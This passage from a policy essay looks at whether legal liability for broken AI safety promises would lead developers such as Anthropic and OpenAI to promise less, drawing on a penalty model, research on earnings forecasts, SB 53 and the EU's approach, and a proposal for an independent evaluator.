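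Gadinis also wants an independent evaluator for Anthropic. He thinks the company is good at writing rules and explaining how it applies them, but "remains exposed on monitoring". He argues that in corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew of the problems well before outsiders did. If the main danger is problems that only insiders know about, testing finished models isn't enough. The evaluator would also need to see incident reports and staff complaints, and be able to speak out when managers object. An evaluator that is appointed by the trust, can be dismissed only by the trust, and has a budget fixed in advance would do this better than one that reports to the chief executive.

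### Would liability make developers promise less?

Developers can avoid liability for broken promises by making fewer promises. In the earlier example, a careful developer gains 6 − 2 = 4 by adopting a restriction. Suppose it breaks the restriction by accident 20% of the time, and outsiders detect half of all breaches. A penalty of P reduces that gain by 0.1P on average, so the developer will stop making the promise if P is above 40. A careless developer that makes the promise and deliberately breaks it gains 6 − 0.5P on average, so it will stop if P is above 12. A penalty between 12 and 40 therefore deters only the careless developer from promising, while a penalty above 40 deters both.

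Research on company earnings forecasts gives some support to the objection. In 1995 US lawmakers made it harder to sue companies over forecasts that turn out wrong. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found in 2001 that technology companies then published more forecasts. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk found in 2009 that companies gave less information of this kind after shareholders sued them. But Joel Houston and colleagues found in 2019 that companies issued fewer forecasts when legal changes made lawsuits less likely, and more when legal changes made lawsuits more likely.

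These results may be compatible. A company that fears lawsuits has a reason to publish bad news early, so that it isn't sued for hiding it, and to avoid announcing targets it might miss. Liability might therefore lead AI developers to disclose more test results but make fewer firm promises about what they will do. Forecasts are only a rough comparison for such promises, since investors ask for forecasts every quarter and can quickly punish a company that doesn't give one.

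The evidence from AI developers themselves is limited. Anthropic dropped most of its unilateral pause pledge 54 days after SB 53 took effect, and its separate compliance framework is consistent with an attempt to limit its legal exposure. But Anthropic cited its rivals as the reason for changing its pledge, and a $1 million fine is unlikely to have worried it. The embarrassment of a state attorney general proving that it broke its word might matter more. OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, five months before California's governor signed SB 53, so developers also weaken their promises when they face no legal penalty for breaking them.

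Lawmakers can reduce the problem by requiring certain promises instead of only enforcing the ones developers volunteer. SB 53 already makes large developers write a framework, so they can't avoid the law by staying silent, but they can keep the framework vague. The EU's direct duty to reduce risk is harder to avoid through vague wording, but officials must judge whether a safeguard is good enough, often with less information than the developer has.
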